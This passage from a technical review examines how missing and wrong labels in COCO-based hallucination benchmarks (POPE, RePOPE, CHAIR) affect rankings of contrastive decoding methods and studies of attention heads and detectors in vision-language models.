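Most of the evidence concerns contrastive decoding, which needs no extra training. The model runs twice at each step, once normally and once in a degraded condition meant to encourage hallucination. Each run gives every candidate token $w$ a score, and the method moves the normal score $\ell_o$ away from the degraded score $\ell_d$:

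$$\ell_{\text{CD}}(w) = \ell_o(w) + \alpha\,\Delta_w \qquad \Delta_w = \ell_o(w) - \ell_d(w)$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the push. An object that the model guesses from context should score about as well in the degraded run, so it should gain little. An object that the model sees should gain more. Four methods differ mainly in how they degrade the second run:

- **VCD** (visual contrastive decoding) adds noise to the image.
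- **ICD** (instruction contrastive decoding) adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model that it is a confused object detector.
- **SID** (self-introspective decoding) keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention inside the model.
- **AvisC** (attentional vision calibration) keeps only the parts that receive unusually high attention.

### Removing labels on purpose

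Chen and colleagues tested whether missing labels change the ranking of these four methods. In their multiple-choice test, CONCOR, the model picks the one labelled object out of five. Co-occurrence determines three of the four unlabelled options, and the fourth is random.

Their main measure, the Contrastive Grounding Margin (CGM), is the push that the labelled object $g$ receives minus the average push that the set $H$ of unlabelled objects receives:

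$$\text{CGM} = \Delta_g - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\Delta_h$$

A positive margin means the method moves the model towards the labelled object. On 2,000 images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mean margin was 3.254 for AvisC, 1.279 for SID, 0.393 for ICD and −0.029 for VCD.

The simulation used the same model and 200 new images:

1. Remove 10% or 20% of the instance annotations, either evenly or with small objects more likely to go.
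2. At 10%, repeat the removal 50 times for each scheme. Rank the results by how many questions now offer a removed object as an "absent" option although it is in the image, then by how many questions have changed options.
3. Take the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as the mild, median and severe cases. At 20%, use one median case per scheme.
4. Recalculate the image-level labels and co-occurrence rates, and choose the three co-occurrence options again. The random option stays the same.
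5. Ask each question five times with the options in rotated positions, and count it as correct if at least three answers are right.

Together with the original labels, this gives nine conditions. In all nine, AvisC had the largest mean margin (3.23 to 3.26), followed by SID (1.21 to 1.32), ICD (0.37 to 0.38) and VCD (0.02 to 0.04).

Accuracy was less stable:

| Annotations removed | Unmodified | VCD | ICD | SID | AvisC |
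|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| 10% evenly, mild | 71.5% | 70.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 10% evenly, median | 68.0% | 67.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| 10% evenly, severe | 65.0% | 64.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| 20% evenly, median | 71.0% | 67.0% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| 10% small first, mild | 68.5% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| 10% small first, median | 71.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
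| 10% small first, severe | 64.0% | 66.0% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| 20% small first, median | 69.5% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 80.5% |

SID ties with AvisC in one condition and beats it in another by one point, which is two questions out of 200. VCD scores below the unmodified model in six conditions and above it in three. These changes don't follow the severity of the label removal. ICD and SID each score 5.5 points higher in the first mild case than with all labels in place, although missing labels should, if anything, make the questions harder. The model samples its answers at random, which probably explains much of this variation.

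#### Why the margin hardly moves

The stable order says little about whether label errors are harmless, because the margin is almost immune to the errors in this simulation. Suppose one of the four "absent" options is really in the image and receives the same push as a labelled object. The margin for that question becomes:

$$\Delta_g - \frac{\Delta_g + 3\Delta_h}{4} = \frac{3}{4}(\Delta_g - \Delta_h)$$

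If this happened in every question, each method would lose a quarter of its margin. AvisC's margin would fall from 3.25 to 2.44, still almost twice SID's original margin. The ranking of the methods could change only if one method treated missed objects very differently from labelled ones.

The removals also affect fewer questions than the 10% and 20% rates suggest, because an image-level label changes only when every object of that category in the image loses its annotation. Chen and colleagues do not report how many questions offered a removed object as an option.

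The simulation also treats COCO's existing labels as complete, so all nine conditions include the annotators' real omissions. It adds no wrongly labelled objects, which are the more common error in POPE. Because the model has to pick one of five objects, a method cannot raise its score by making the model answer "yes" more often.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the test with 200 images each from Open Images and Objects365, two datasets with their own labels. The order by margin was the same, which is better evidence that the order does not come from COCO's errors. The order does change with model size, $\alpha$ and the type of test. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, VCD's margin is higher than ICD's. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 on the 7B model puts ICD ahead of SID on accuracy, by 83.2% to 77.2%. When the 7B model writes full descriptions for the AMBER test, SID has the lowest hallucination score, 8.0,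 while AvisC's 10.7 is slightly worse than the unmodified model's 10.6.

### How POPE rewards extra "yes" answers

Chen and colleagues also ran the four methods on all 9,000 of POPE's COCO questions, scored with the original labels:

| Method | "Yes" questions correct | "No" questions correct | Yes rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74.36% | 91.89% | 41.23% | 83.12% |
| SID | 78.31% | 91.09% | 43.61% | 84.70% |
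| AvisC | 76.02% | 92.96% | 41.53% | 84.49% |
| VCD | 76.64% | 89.64% | 43.50% | 83.14% |
| ICD | 72.91% | 92.98% | 39.97% | 82.94% |

AvisC improves accuracy on questions about both labelled and unlabelled objects. SID and VCD produce more "yes" answers to both, which raises accuracy on labelled objects but lowers it on unlabelled ones. SID has the highest overall accuracy, by 0.21 percentage points, or 19 questions. According to Neuhaus and Hein's labels, 494 of the benchmark's 9,000 reference answers are wrong and another 815 are ambiguous.

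A lead of 19 questions would be weak evidence that SID is better, even with perfect labels. SID is ahead by 103 on the "yes" questions and behind by 84 on the "no" questions, so the two methods give different answers to at least 187 questions. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either method, a gap of 19 or more would occur nearly a fifth of the time.

The effect of relabelling on each method can be estimated only roughly, because the published figures do not show how each method answered the mislabelled questions. Suppose that the difference between a method and the unmodified model is spread evenly over all questions with the same original label. Of the 4,500 questions labelled "yes", 3,462 have correct labels and 417 become "no" questions in RePOPE. Raising the share of "yes" answers to these 4,500 questions by one percentage point therefore yields a net gain of about 30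 correct answers, compared with 45 under the original labels. Raising the share of "no" answers to the questions labelled "no" by one point yields about 42, also compared with 45. Relabelling reduces the gain from extra "yes" answers by about a third and the gain from extra "no" answers by only 8%.

| Method | Correct answers gained, POPE labels | Projected gain, RePOPE labels |
|---|---|---|
| SID | +142 | +87 |
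| AvisC | +123 | +95 |
| VCD | +1 | −24 |
| ICD | −16 | +1 |

The projected order is AvisC, SID, ICD, VCD, the same as the order by margin in CONCOR. AvisC's projected lead over SID is only eight questions, so it is safest to treat them as tied. On F1, which gives more weight to "yes" answers, SID's lead of 0.6 points would shrink to about 0.4.

Assuming that label errors are spread evenly probably favours the methods that raise the yes rate. Their extra "yes" answers come mostly from questions on which the model was undecided, and those questions are likely to include a disproportionate number of scooters and teddy bears. If so, SID and VCD would lose more than the table shows.

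The yes rates of competing methods can differ much more than this. Shi, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, report that ICD has higher mean POPE accuracy than VCD (82.96% against 82.27%) but lower F1 (81.56% against 83.16%). Since POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, these scores imply yes rates of about 42% for ICD and 55% for VCD. Under the even-spread assumption, relabelling would roughly triple ICD's lead on accuracy and halve VCD's lead on F1.

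### Matching the gains without any contrast

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that contrastive decoding improves POPE scores mainly by making models answer "yes" more often. In VCD's degraded run, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 28.2% of the random split's questions, compared with 39.2% in the normal run. VCD moves the model's answer scores away from those of the degraded run, and because that run leans towards "no", this pushes answers towards "yes" whether or not the object is there.

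To test this, they built two methods unrelated to hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives accuracy on POPE's COCO questions, with the yes rate in brackets. The model used greedy decoding, meaning it always chose its most probable answer.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
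|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% (39.2%) | 85.8% (40.4%) | 83.6% (42.6%) |
| VCD | 88.6% (46.4%) | 86.2% (48.8%) | 81.9% (53.1%) |
| SID | 87.9% (42.4%) | 85.1% (45.1%) | 82.3% (47.9%) |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% (40.2%) | 86.2% (41.6%) | 83.7% (44.0%) |
| Close calls set to "yes" | 89.6% (44.2%) | 87.3% (46.5%) | 83.6% (50.1%) |

Answering "yes" whenever the model is nearly undecided beats VCD on all three splits. Pushing answers toward "yes" is also harmful when a model already says "yes" too often. On the adversarial questions from GQA, another image dataset, VCD raised the yes rate from 54.0% to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

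Yin and colleagues attribute the COCO gains to VCD reducing the model's bias towards "no". Wrong labels account for part of that apparent bias. Half of the random split's stored answers are "yes", compared with only 41.8% in RePOPE, which is much closer to LLaVA's 39.2%. Under the even-spread projection, VCD's gain on this split falls from 45 questions to about four, and the gain from setting close calls to "yes" falls from 75 to about 39.

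Some papers treat a balanced yes rate as a goal in itself. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also ranks methods by their "yes-ratio gap", with smaller gaps ranked higher. If the target is the 50% yes rate in POPE's stored answers, a method that reached it on the COCO questions would exceed the yes rate in the corrected answers by six to eight percentage points.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, replaced the contrastive step with a single constant, added to the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores on all 9,000 COCO questions. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat VCD, ICD and SID. They chose it on the same questions that they used for scoring, so 86.86% is a best case. They also chose it using POPE's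 labels. "Yes" is the right answer less often under corrected labels, so the best constant for those would be lower.

#### The choice of baseline

Token filtering also inflates many published gains, whatever the quality of the labels. Contrastive methods usually drop every token whose probability is below some fraction of the top token's, often a tenth. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model is asked about a cell phone that is absent and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Plain sampling therefore gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The filter removes "yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the answer is always right.

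The filter therefore makes sampling behave much like greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues say it accounts for nearly all of the gains over a sampling baseline. On GQA's adversarial questions, the filter alone gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1.2 points of VCD's 1.3-point gain, but on the random questions it gave only 1.6 of 2.8 points.

VCD's original result used sampling as the baseline, and VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the random split from 81.33% to 87.16%, according to *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026). Results from Yin and colleagues imply that the unmodified model has an F1 of about 85.5% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding alone could therefore explain about four points of the 5.8-point gain, although the two papers' setups may differ.

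### Methods scored on both sets of labels

A search found no papers that rank contrastive decoding methods on both POPE and RePOPE, so the projections above remain untested. The closest case is the pair of InternVL2.5 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested with and without extra preference training (MPO). The MPO versions have higher yes rates and lower F1 scores. Correcting the labels widens the F1 gap, as the noise formulas predict, from 0.3 to 0.5 points for the 8B model and from 1.3 to 3.1 points for the 26B model.

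The mitigation paper *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) introduced POPE-R, a corrected version of POPE, before RePOPE existed. POPE-R fixes labels such as "bowl" for a plate and drops ambiguous cases. It also counts "TV" for a computer monitor as an error, although COCO's TV category includes monitors. Scores on POPE-R and RePOPE are therefore not interchangeable.

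Comparing a method with its own baseline removes some measurement problems. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* surveyed six papers that report gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Five of the gains were smaller than the 6.13-point difference in F1 caused by changing how answers are read. The paper notes that a gain is still informative if the method's answers and the baseline's are read the same way. Label errors cancel out less completely, even though both are scored against the same wrong labels. If the method answers yes more often than the baseline, it gets more undeserved credit for objects wrongly labeled as present.

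For newer models, the differences between methods are often very small. *SAVAA* (2026) compares four methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. On the random split, averaged over COCO and two other image sources, the unmodified model has an F1 of 93.09% and the four methods range from 92.68% to 93.17%. Correcting the COCO labels changed the F1 of most models Neuhaus and Hein tested by more than that half-point range, so the original labels are not accurate enough to determine which of these methods is best.

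### CHAIR favours the opposite habit

POPE's wrong labels mostly improve the scores of methods that confirm more objects, while CHAIR's missing labels improve the scores of methods that name fewer. The same label set can therefore make one method look better on POPE and another look better on CHAIR.

Shi and colleagues show that lower CHAIR scores can be closely tied to captions leaving objects out. Their method edits the model's hidden states, and at its standard strength it lowers the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that CHAIR flags from 53.0% to 47.8%. Recall, the share of labelled objects that the captions mention, falls only from 81.0% to about 80%. A setting that suppresses suspected hallucinations more strongly lowers the flagged share to 38.6%, but recall drops to 74.5%. Some of the objects lost at that setting are probably missed objects, since CLOSE removed these much faster than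 correctly labelled ones.

Small differences in CHAIR scores are also hard to interpret. Bendre and colleagues scored 500 captions per method. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR flagged 28.8% of captions with VCD and 29.6% with SID, a difference of four captions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the order was reversed, with 57.2% for VCD and 51.8% for SID. Greedy decoding without contrast had the lowest rate on both models, at 22.8% and 50.0%. Its lead of six to seven points over VCD is harder to attribute to a few objects missing from the annotations, but confirming it would require checking the flagged objects against the images.

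## Studies of internal causes that rely on COCO labels

Some mitigation methods are based on claims about what happens inside a model when it hallucinates. SID and AvisC, for example, select parts of the image by how much attention they receive. Research on these internal causes often depends on COCO too. To compare a model's internal states for real and invented objects, researchers need examples of both, and many take them from CHAIR or POPE. If some of the "invented" objects are in the images, the study partly compares real objects with other real objects.

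### Where the labels enter

Researchers typically sort the objects a model names into real and hallucinated, compare an internal signal between the two groups, and find the parts of the model where the signal differs most. They then alter those parts and score the altered model, usually with labels from the same dataset.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) followed this procedure with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Each head sets how strongly the current token draws on earlier tokens, including those that represent the image.

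1. The model described 200 COCO images, and a scorer based on CHAIR sorted the object words into grounded and hallucinated.
2. Sandhu and colleagues ranked the heads by how much their attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words.
3. They switched off heads one at a time, including some from outside the shortlist, and measured the change in the log probability of the hallucinated words. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effect, which lie in 19 different layers.
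4. They trained a small add-on that changes only those heads. Each training example paired a human COCO caption, as the preferred answer, with a hallucinated caption from the model.
5. They added a penalty during generation. When the 32 heads put less than 8% of their attention on the image, words from a COCO-based list of objects become less likely.
6. They scored the result with CHAIR on 400 other COCO images.

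The share of captions that CHAIR flagged fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, and the per-instance score fell from 15.6% to 9.6%.

Wrong labels can affect nearly every step. In step 3, suppose the model correctly names a small chair that the annotators missed. Switching off a head that helps the model recognize the chair lowers the probability of the word "chair", so the procedure would wrongly count that head as one that promotes hallucination.

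Step 6 used 400 new images, which guards against a result that holds only for the first 200. But the same annotation process produced the labels for both sets, so a habit among annotators, such as overlooking distant chairs, affects both selection and scoring.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, used CHAIR's labels to support a claim about why models hallucinate. They measured how much the image changes a model's prediction of the next token. If $P$ is the model's probability distribution over next tokens with the image and $Q$ is the distribution without it, their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

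$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Ye and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B write captions and used CHAIR to divide the tokens into truthful and hallucinated. The divergence is zero when the image makes no difference, and its average was lower for the hallucinated tokens. They took this as a sign that hallucinations come mainly from the model's language priors.

Studies based on POPE use its stored answers in the same way. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) tests whether a detector that reads attention heads can recognise wrong answers among forced "yes" or "no" answers. The detector scores 0.962 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.974 for Qwen3-VL-8B. A detector given only the forced answer scores 0.500, so a preference for "yes" or "no" does not explain the result, but this control does not test whether POPE's answers are correct.

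### What random label errors do

Suppose a share $p$ of the "hallucinated" group consists of real objects, and a share $q$ of the "real" group consists of hallucinations. Let $\mu_H$ and $\mu_R$ be the average signal for true hallucinations and for real objects. If misfiled objects have the same average signal as others of their true kind, the measured averages are:

$$\mu'_H = (1-p)\,\mu_H + p\,\mu_R \qquad \mu'_R = (1-q)\,\mu_R + q\,\mu_H$$

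Subtracting them gives:

$$\mu'_H - \mu'_R = (1-p-q)(\mu_H - \mu_R)$$

Many papers report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random hallucination a higher score than a random real object. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To see how label errors change a true AUROC of $A$, draw one object from each labelled group. With probability $(1-p)(1-q)$ both are filed correctly, and the hallucination scores higher with probability $A$. With probability $pq$ both are misfiled, and the object from the "hallucinated" group scores higher with probability $1-A$. Otherwise both objects are of the same kind, and each is equally likely to score higher. Adding these cases gives:

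$$A' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-p-q)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

AUROC's distance from 0.5 therefore shrinks by the same factor as the difference in averages. This derivation requires misfiled objects to have the same distribution of scores as others of their true kind, which is a stronger assumption than equal averages.

Wang and Lai's check of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions gives a realistic value for $p$. Of the 313 flagged objects that remained after they applied their word rules, 74 (24%) were in the image or on a category boundary. With $p$ = 0.24 and $q$ = 0, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.84. If 8% of the "real" group were also hallucinations, which is the upper limit from their controls, the measured AUROC would drop to 0.81.

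The 24% does not include word-matching errors. When these are included, at most 28% of the objects that CHAIR flagged for this model were real hallucinations, so $p$ would be about 0.72 or more in a study that used the official labels unchanged.

| Share of "hallucinated" group misfiled ($q$ = 0) | True AUROC 0.80 | True AUROC 0.95 | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
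| 24% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 72% | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Random errors make a signal look weaker, but they do not create one. They also do not change how the heads rank, because every head's difference shrinks by the same factor. The main drawback is that smaller differences take more examples to detect. When a difference shrinks to 76% of its size, detecting it with the same confidence takes about 1.7 times as many examples. Sandhu and colleagues ranked 1,024 heads using captions of 200 images. At the rate in Wang and Lai's test, those captions would contain about 170 flagged objects.

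### When the errors follow visibility

Label errors can correlate with the signals these studies measure. COCO's annotators mostly missed objects that are small, partly hidden or in the background. A model may rely less on the image when it names such an object, because the object covers few image tokens and is hard to make out. When missed objects are counted as hallucinations, the "hallucinated" group mixes absent objects with objects that are present but hard to see.

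Let $\mu_M$ be the average signal for missed objects. If no hallucinations are filed as real, the measured difference is:

$$\mu'_H - \mu_R = (1-p)(\mu_H - \mu_R) + p\,(\mu_M - \mu_R)$$

The second term rewards signals that react to visibility. It can change which heads a study selects, as in this invented example with $p$ = 0.24:

| Drop in attention to the image, compared with labelled objects | Head A | Head B |
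|---|---|---|
| At true hallucinations | 10 points | 6 points |
| At missed objects | 0 points | 20 points |
| **Measured at "hallucinated" objects** | **7.6 points** | **9.4 points** |

Head A reacts more strongly to hallucination, but the study would pick head B, which reacts mostly to objects that are hard to see.

Detectors can tie for the same reason. Suppose one detector ranks a true hallucination above a labelled object 95% of the time and treats missed objects like any other real object. Its measured AUROC is 0.84. Another detector ranks true hallucinations above labelled objects only 80% of the time, but gives missed objects even higher scores and ranks them above labelled objects 98% of the time. Its measured AUROC is also 0.84:

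$$0.76 \times 0.80 + 0.24 \times 0.98 \approx 0.84$$

If missed objects are 6% of all the real objects a model names, as in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, correct labels would raise the first detector's score to 0.95. The second detector's score would fall to about 0.76 if it ranked hallucinations above missed objects only 10% of the time.

#### Predictable objects

Besides visibility, missed objects and hallucinations share a tendency to fit the scene, which matters for the measure that Ye and colleagues use. After a caption has described a dining room, the next word might be "chair" with a probability of 60% without the image and 80% with it. If every other word is treated as a single alternative, the KL divergence is about 0.09. If the next word is "zebra", with a probability of 0.1% without the image and 80% with it, the divergence is about 5.0. The divergence can differ this much even when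 both objects are in the picture and equally visible.

A correctly named chair that the annotators missed could therefore have a low divergence because chairs are common in dining rooms. Ye and colleagues' finding may still be right, since true hallucinations probably also depend less on the image. A stronger test would compare mentions of the same category after similar text, such as mentions of chairs that are in the image and chairs that are not.

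Ye and colleagues' training method depends less on the CHAIR result. It gives more weight to tokens with high divergence and does not require identifying which tokens are hallucinated. They tested it on seven sets of reasoning problems and report an average improvement of 18.7%. Answers were scored by exact match with the correct answer, so objects missing from COCO's labels do not affect those scores.

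### Token position and the October 2026 robustness study

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, a different group from the one behind CONCOR, asked what such detectors respond to. They tested seven detection methods on six VLMs, with captions of 5,000 COCO images and CHAIR's labels. Two methods use only the model's output probabilities. The other five read internal signals:

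- **SVAR** adds up the attention from an object word to the image.
- **PAS** adds up the attention from an object word to the caption written so far.
- **IC** measures how well the object can be predicted from the model's representation of the image.
- **CL** and **GLSim** measure how similar the internal representations of the word and the image are.

They compared the seven methods with a baseline that ignores the image and the model and uses only how far into the caption the object first appears. Averaged over the six models, this position divided by caption length had an AUROC of 80.5%, while the best method, SVAR, had 81.3%. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the position baseline beat all seven methods, with 84.6%.

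Chen and colleagues suggest that models name large, obvious objects first and smaller ones later, and that the smaller ones are more prone to hallucination. COCO's annotation errors could also explain some of the link between position in the caption and hallucination. If models mention small objects late and annotators often miss them, then correct mentions late in a caption are more likely to be counted as hallucinations.

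The labels also affect how the study separates hallucinations by cause. Chen and colleagues replaced the image with a blank grey one, kept the caption, and checked whether the model still predicted the same object word. If it did, they classed the hallucination as language-based. Detectors that read internal signals beat the other two methods only on this group. But the model might also predict "chair" from a caption about a dining room when the original image does show a chair that the annotators missed. The language-based group could therefore contain correct mentions of predictable objects.

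#### Findings that do not depend on the labels

Label errors affect other parts of the study much less. To test whether detectors use position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object word, which moved the word closer to the start. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with neutral text of similar length, which removed the earlier content but kept the word's position. They then compared each word's score before and after, which doesn't require deciding whether the object is in the image. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the fall in SVAR's score and 98% of the fall in PAS's, but only about 20% for CL.

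Chen and colleagues also asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. SVAR and PAS then performed close to chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B. A change in label quality does not explain the drop, because the main comparison uses only objects that appear in the captions from both prompts, and their labels are the same in both conditions. Without this restriction, the new prompt could easily have added more objects that annotators missed.

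#### What removing "orange" tested

Chen and colleagues left "orange" out of their main analysis because CHAIR does not distinguish the colour from the fruit. They report that including it does not change their conclusions, and that their results hold when they filter out other words that do not refer to objects. These checks address word-matching errors but not objects that the annotators failed to label.

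Wang and Lai's counts suggest that many label errors remain for Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing "orange" and words that are not nouns from CHAIR's official count leaves 316 flagged objects, of which at most 166 are real hallucinations, even if every doubtful or borderline case counts as one. If the label errors were random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of at most 76%, but SVAR's was 79.3%. The two studies used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that SVAR also gives high scores to many of the mislabeled words.

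### Which claims are most at risk

The same reasoning puts a limit on how much label errors can explain. If a detector could not tell true hallucinations from real objects at all, but ranked every misfiled object above every labelled one, its measured AUROC with $p$ = 0.24 would be:

$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.24 \times 1 = 0.62$$

PAS had an AUROC of 84.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. If at most 24% of the objects flagged as hallucinated in that model's output were wrongly flagged, PAS must rank true hallucinations above labelled objects at least 79% of the time. The model's internal signals therefore do differ between the two groups, although the difference may reflect token position. For Qwen3-VL-8B, roughly half or more of the flagged objects may be wrongly flagged, so the same calculation gives a much weaker lower bound. If 60% were wrongly flagged, SVAR could reach its AUROC of 79.3% even if it detected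 true hallucinations no better than chance.

**Low attention to the image.** The evidence that models attend less to the image when they produce "hallucinated" words is stronger than the evidence for any explanation. A model may attend less because it is relying on language, because the object is small, or because the word comes late in the caption. Comparing "hallucinated" words with all labelled objects cannot separate these explanations, because the labelled group contains more large objects that the model names early.

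Claims about which heads or layers cause hallucination are more fragile, because they depend on small differences between many heads or layers. *MAP* (2025) examined LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of images from POPE's random split. It translated hidden states from each layer into word probabilities and found that signals for objects in the image converge after layer 24. If small objects become recognisable in different layers from large ones, counting objects that annotators missed as absent could shift the layer where the signals appear to converge.

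The best layers can also change with the dataset. Chen and colleagues chose each detector's layers by its performance on a sample of captions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, PAS worked best at layer 14 on COCO and at layer 34 on Objects365. SVAR's best range moved from layers 2–21 to layers 10–35. The datasets differ in their images as well as their labels, so label errors may not have contributed to the shift. Still, the shift is a reason not to treat a layer number from COCO alone as a fact about the model.

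Some researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate real from hallucinated objects in a model's hidden states. The probe finds a direction in the space of hidden states, and researchers move the states along it to try to reduce hallucination. If label errors are random, the difference between the two groups' average hidden states gets shorter but keeps its direction. Objects that annotators missed shift the direction towards whatever distinguishes hard-to-see objects from easy ones. Moving the states along that shifted direction would make the model leave out small objects that are really there.

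**Effects of interventions.** Sandhu and colleagues' main result is harder to attribute to label errors. They trained the same add-on on 32 randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer. On 200 test images, CHAIR flagged 40.0% of captions with the random heads, about the same as for the original model, and 10.0% with the selected heads. The selected heads clearly influence what the model writes in a way that the random heads do not.

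Missed objects are also too few to account for the whole improvement. The earlier guess, based on Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, was that missed objects and ambiguous cases make up 18% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's flagged objects. If so, removing all of them would lower the per-instance score from 15.6% to about 13%, but the measured score was 9.6%.

The control does not show whether the heads reduce invention or make the model generally reluctant to name objects it is unsure of. The altered model wrote 30 words per caption instead of 61, and its recall of labelled objects fell from 78% to 70%. Sandhu and colleagues describe the altered model as more conservative. They also limited all models to the same maximum length, but the altered model still wrote shorter captions. COCO outlines most labelled objects, so splitting the loss of recall by object size would show whether the intervention mainly removes mentions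 of small objects.

### A detector scored on corrected labels

A search found no study of attention heads, layers or hidden states that repeats its analysis with corrected labels. The closest evidence comes from Ding and Zhang, who scored the same detector on POPE and RePOPE. Their system, SpecLook, first has a small model answer from the whole image and, where useful, look at an enlarged region. It also uses a larger model for uncertain questions. SpecLook then gives each answer a reliability score, based on the models' confidence and on whether the small model's answer stays the same after the closer look. The score does not use hidden states or attention, so the comparison tests how labels affect a detector's measured performance but provides no direct evidence about internal causes.

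| AUROC for detecting wrong answers | POPE labels | RePOPE labels |
|---|---|---|
| SpecLook's score, DeepEyes-7B as the larger model | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| SpecLook's score, Thyme-RL as the larger model | 80.4% | 89.0% |
| Small model's confidence, with DeepEyes-7B | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Score from SpecEyes, a rival system, with DeepEyes-7B | 44.4% | 55.5% |

The answers and scores are the same in both columns. Correcting the labels and dropping ambiguous questions raised every AUROC by about nine points or more but did not change the order of the scores.

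Ding and Zhang looked more closely at questions where the small model answered confidently and proposed no region to enlarge. Under POPE's labels, 234 of these answers are wrong. RePOPE reverses the label in 137 cases, which makes the answer correct, and drops the question as ambiguous in another 41. The other 56 answers, 24% of the 234, remain errors. Accuracy on these questions rises from 94.0% to 98.0%.

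Of the 234 answers, 225 are "no" to questions about objects that POPE lists as present. POPE's three splits share these questions, so the 225 answers probably come from only about 75 different ones.

The table also contains evidence that the label errors are not random. Random errors move an AUROC towards 50% but cannot move it past 50% as long as $p+q$ is below 1. The AUROC of the SpecEyes score was below 50% on the old labels, where more confident answers were marked wrong more often, but is above 50% on the corrected labels. The label errors must therefore have been concentrated among confident answers, as they would be if a model confidently and correctly denied that a scooter was a motorcycle.

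SpecLook's own score departs from the random case in the opposite direction. The accuracies that Ding and Zhang report for the faster version of SpecLook imply about 840 wrong answers on POPE and 420 on RePOPE, so at least half of the answers originally counted as wrong had a wrong or ambiguous label. If the answers with these labels had scored like other correct ones, an AUROC of 89.6% would have been about 70% on the old labels. It was 80.5%, so many of these answers must have had fairly low scores. Because the directions differ, no single correction factor would fix both results.

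### Controls that would separate the explanations

Researchers who used POPE can rerun their analysis with the corrected labels in RePOPE. This requires no new annotation and, if they saved the internal signals, no new run of the model. CHAIR studies need new checks, but the task is small. For 200 captions, two people could check about 170 flagged objects against the images and set ambiguous cases aside. They should also check a sample of the accepted objects, since hallucinated objects that match a wrong label would otherwise stay in the "real" group.

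Researchers cannot directly match hallucinated objects with real ones by size, because an absent object has no size. They can instead measure how an internal signal, such as attention to the image, changes with size among correctly labelled objects. If attention is as low for small real chairs as for chairs counted as hallucinated, the signal may track visibility. Visibility is a less likely explanation if attention is clearly lower for the hallucinated group than for even the smallest and most hidden real objects. The compared words should also appear at similar positions in the caption.

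Researchers could take a photograph with a labelled chair, remove the chair with an image editor, and run the model on both versions with the same text. The word, its position and the rest of the scene stay the same, so a change in the signal comes from the edit. The researchers would need to check that no second chair remains and that the edit left no visible traces. Removing an equally large patch of background from other copies would show how much editing itself affects the signal. The blank-image test by Chen and colleagues is a cruder version because it removes the whole scene along with the object.

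**Separate labels for selection and scoring.** *V-SEAM* (2025) identifies attention heads on GQA, transfers them to POPE, and compares them with heads chosen from POPE samples. Errors specific to POPE's labels cannot influence which heads are chosen on GQA. *CAI* (2025) selects heads without hallucination labels, by finding those that respond differently to caption requests and to other questions about the same kinds of images. It still uses CHAIR as one of its measures of success.

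*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* tests its detector on Pascal VOC, which has labels for 20 object categories, as well as on POPE. A result that holds on both datasets is less likely to come from COCO's synonym list or category definitions. Agreement does less to rule out an effect of object visibility, because annotators of any dataset are more likely to miss a small, half-hidden chair than a large one in the foreground.

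## Tests whose absent objects were checked

Test designers can have people confirm that an object is absent instead of assuming so because it is unlabelled. The amount of work depends on how many categories people have to check. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators look three times for each of COCO's 80 categories in every image. Doing the same for POPE's 500 images would take 120,000 checks, while checking only the objects in its 4,500 "no" questions three times each would take 13,500. Most of the 120,000 checks would be for categories that no question mentions.

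### Present, absent and unknown

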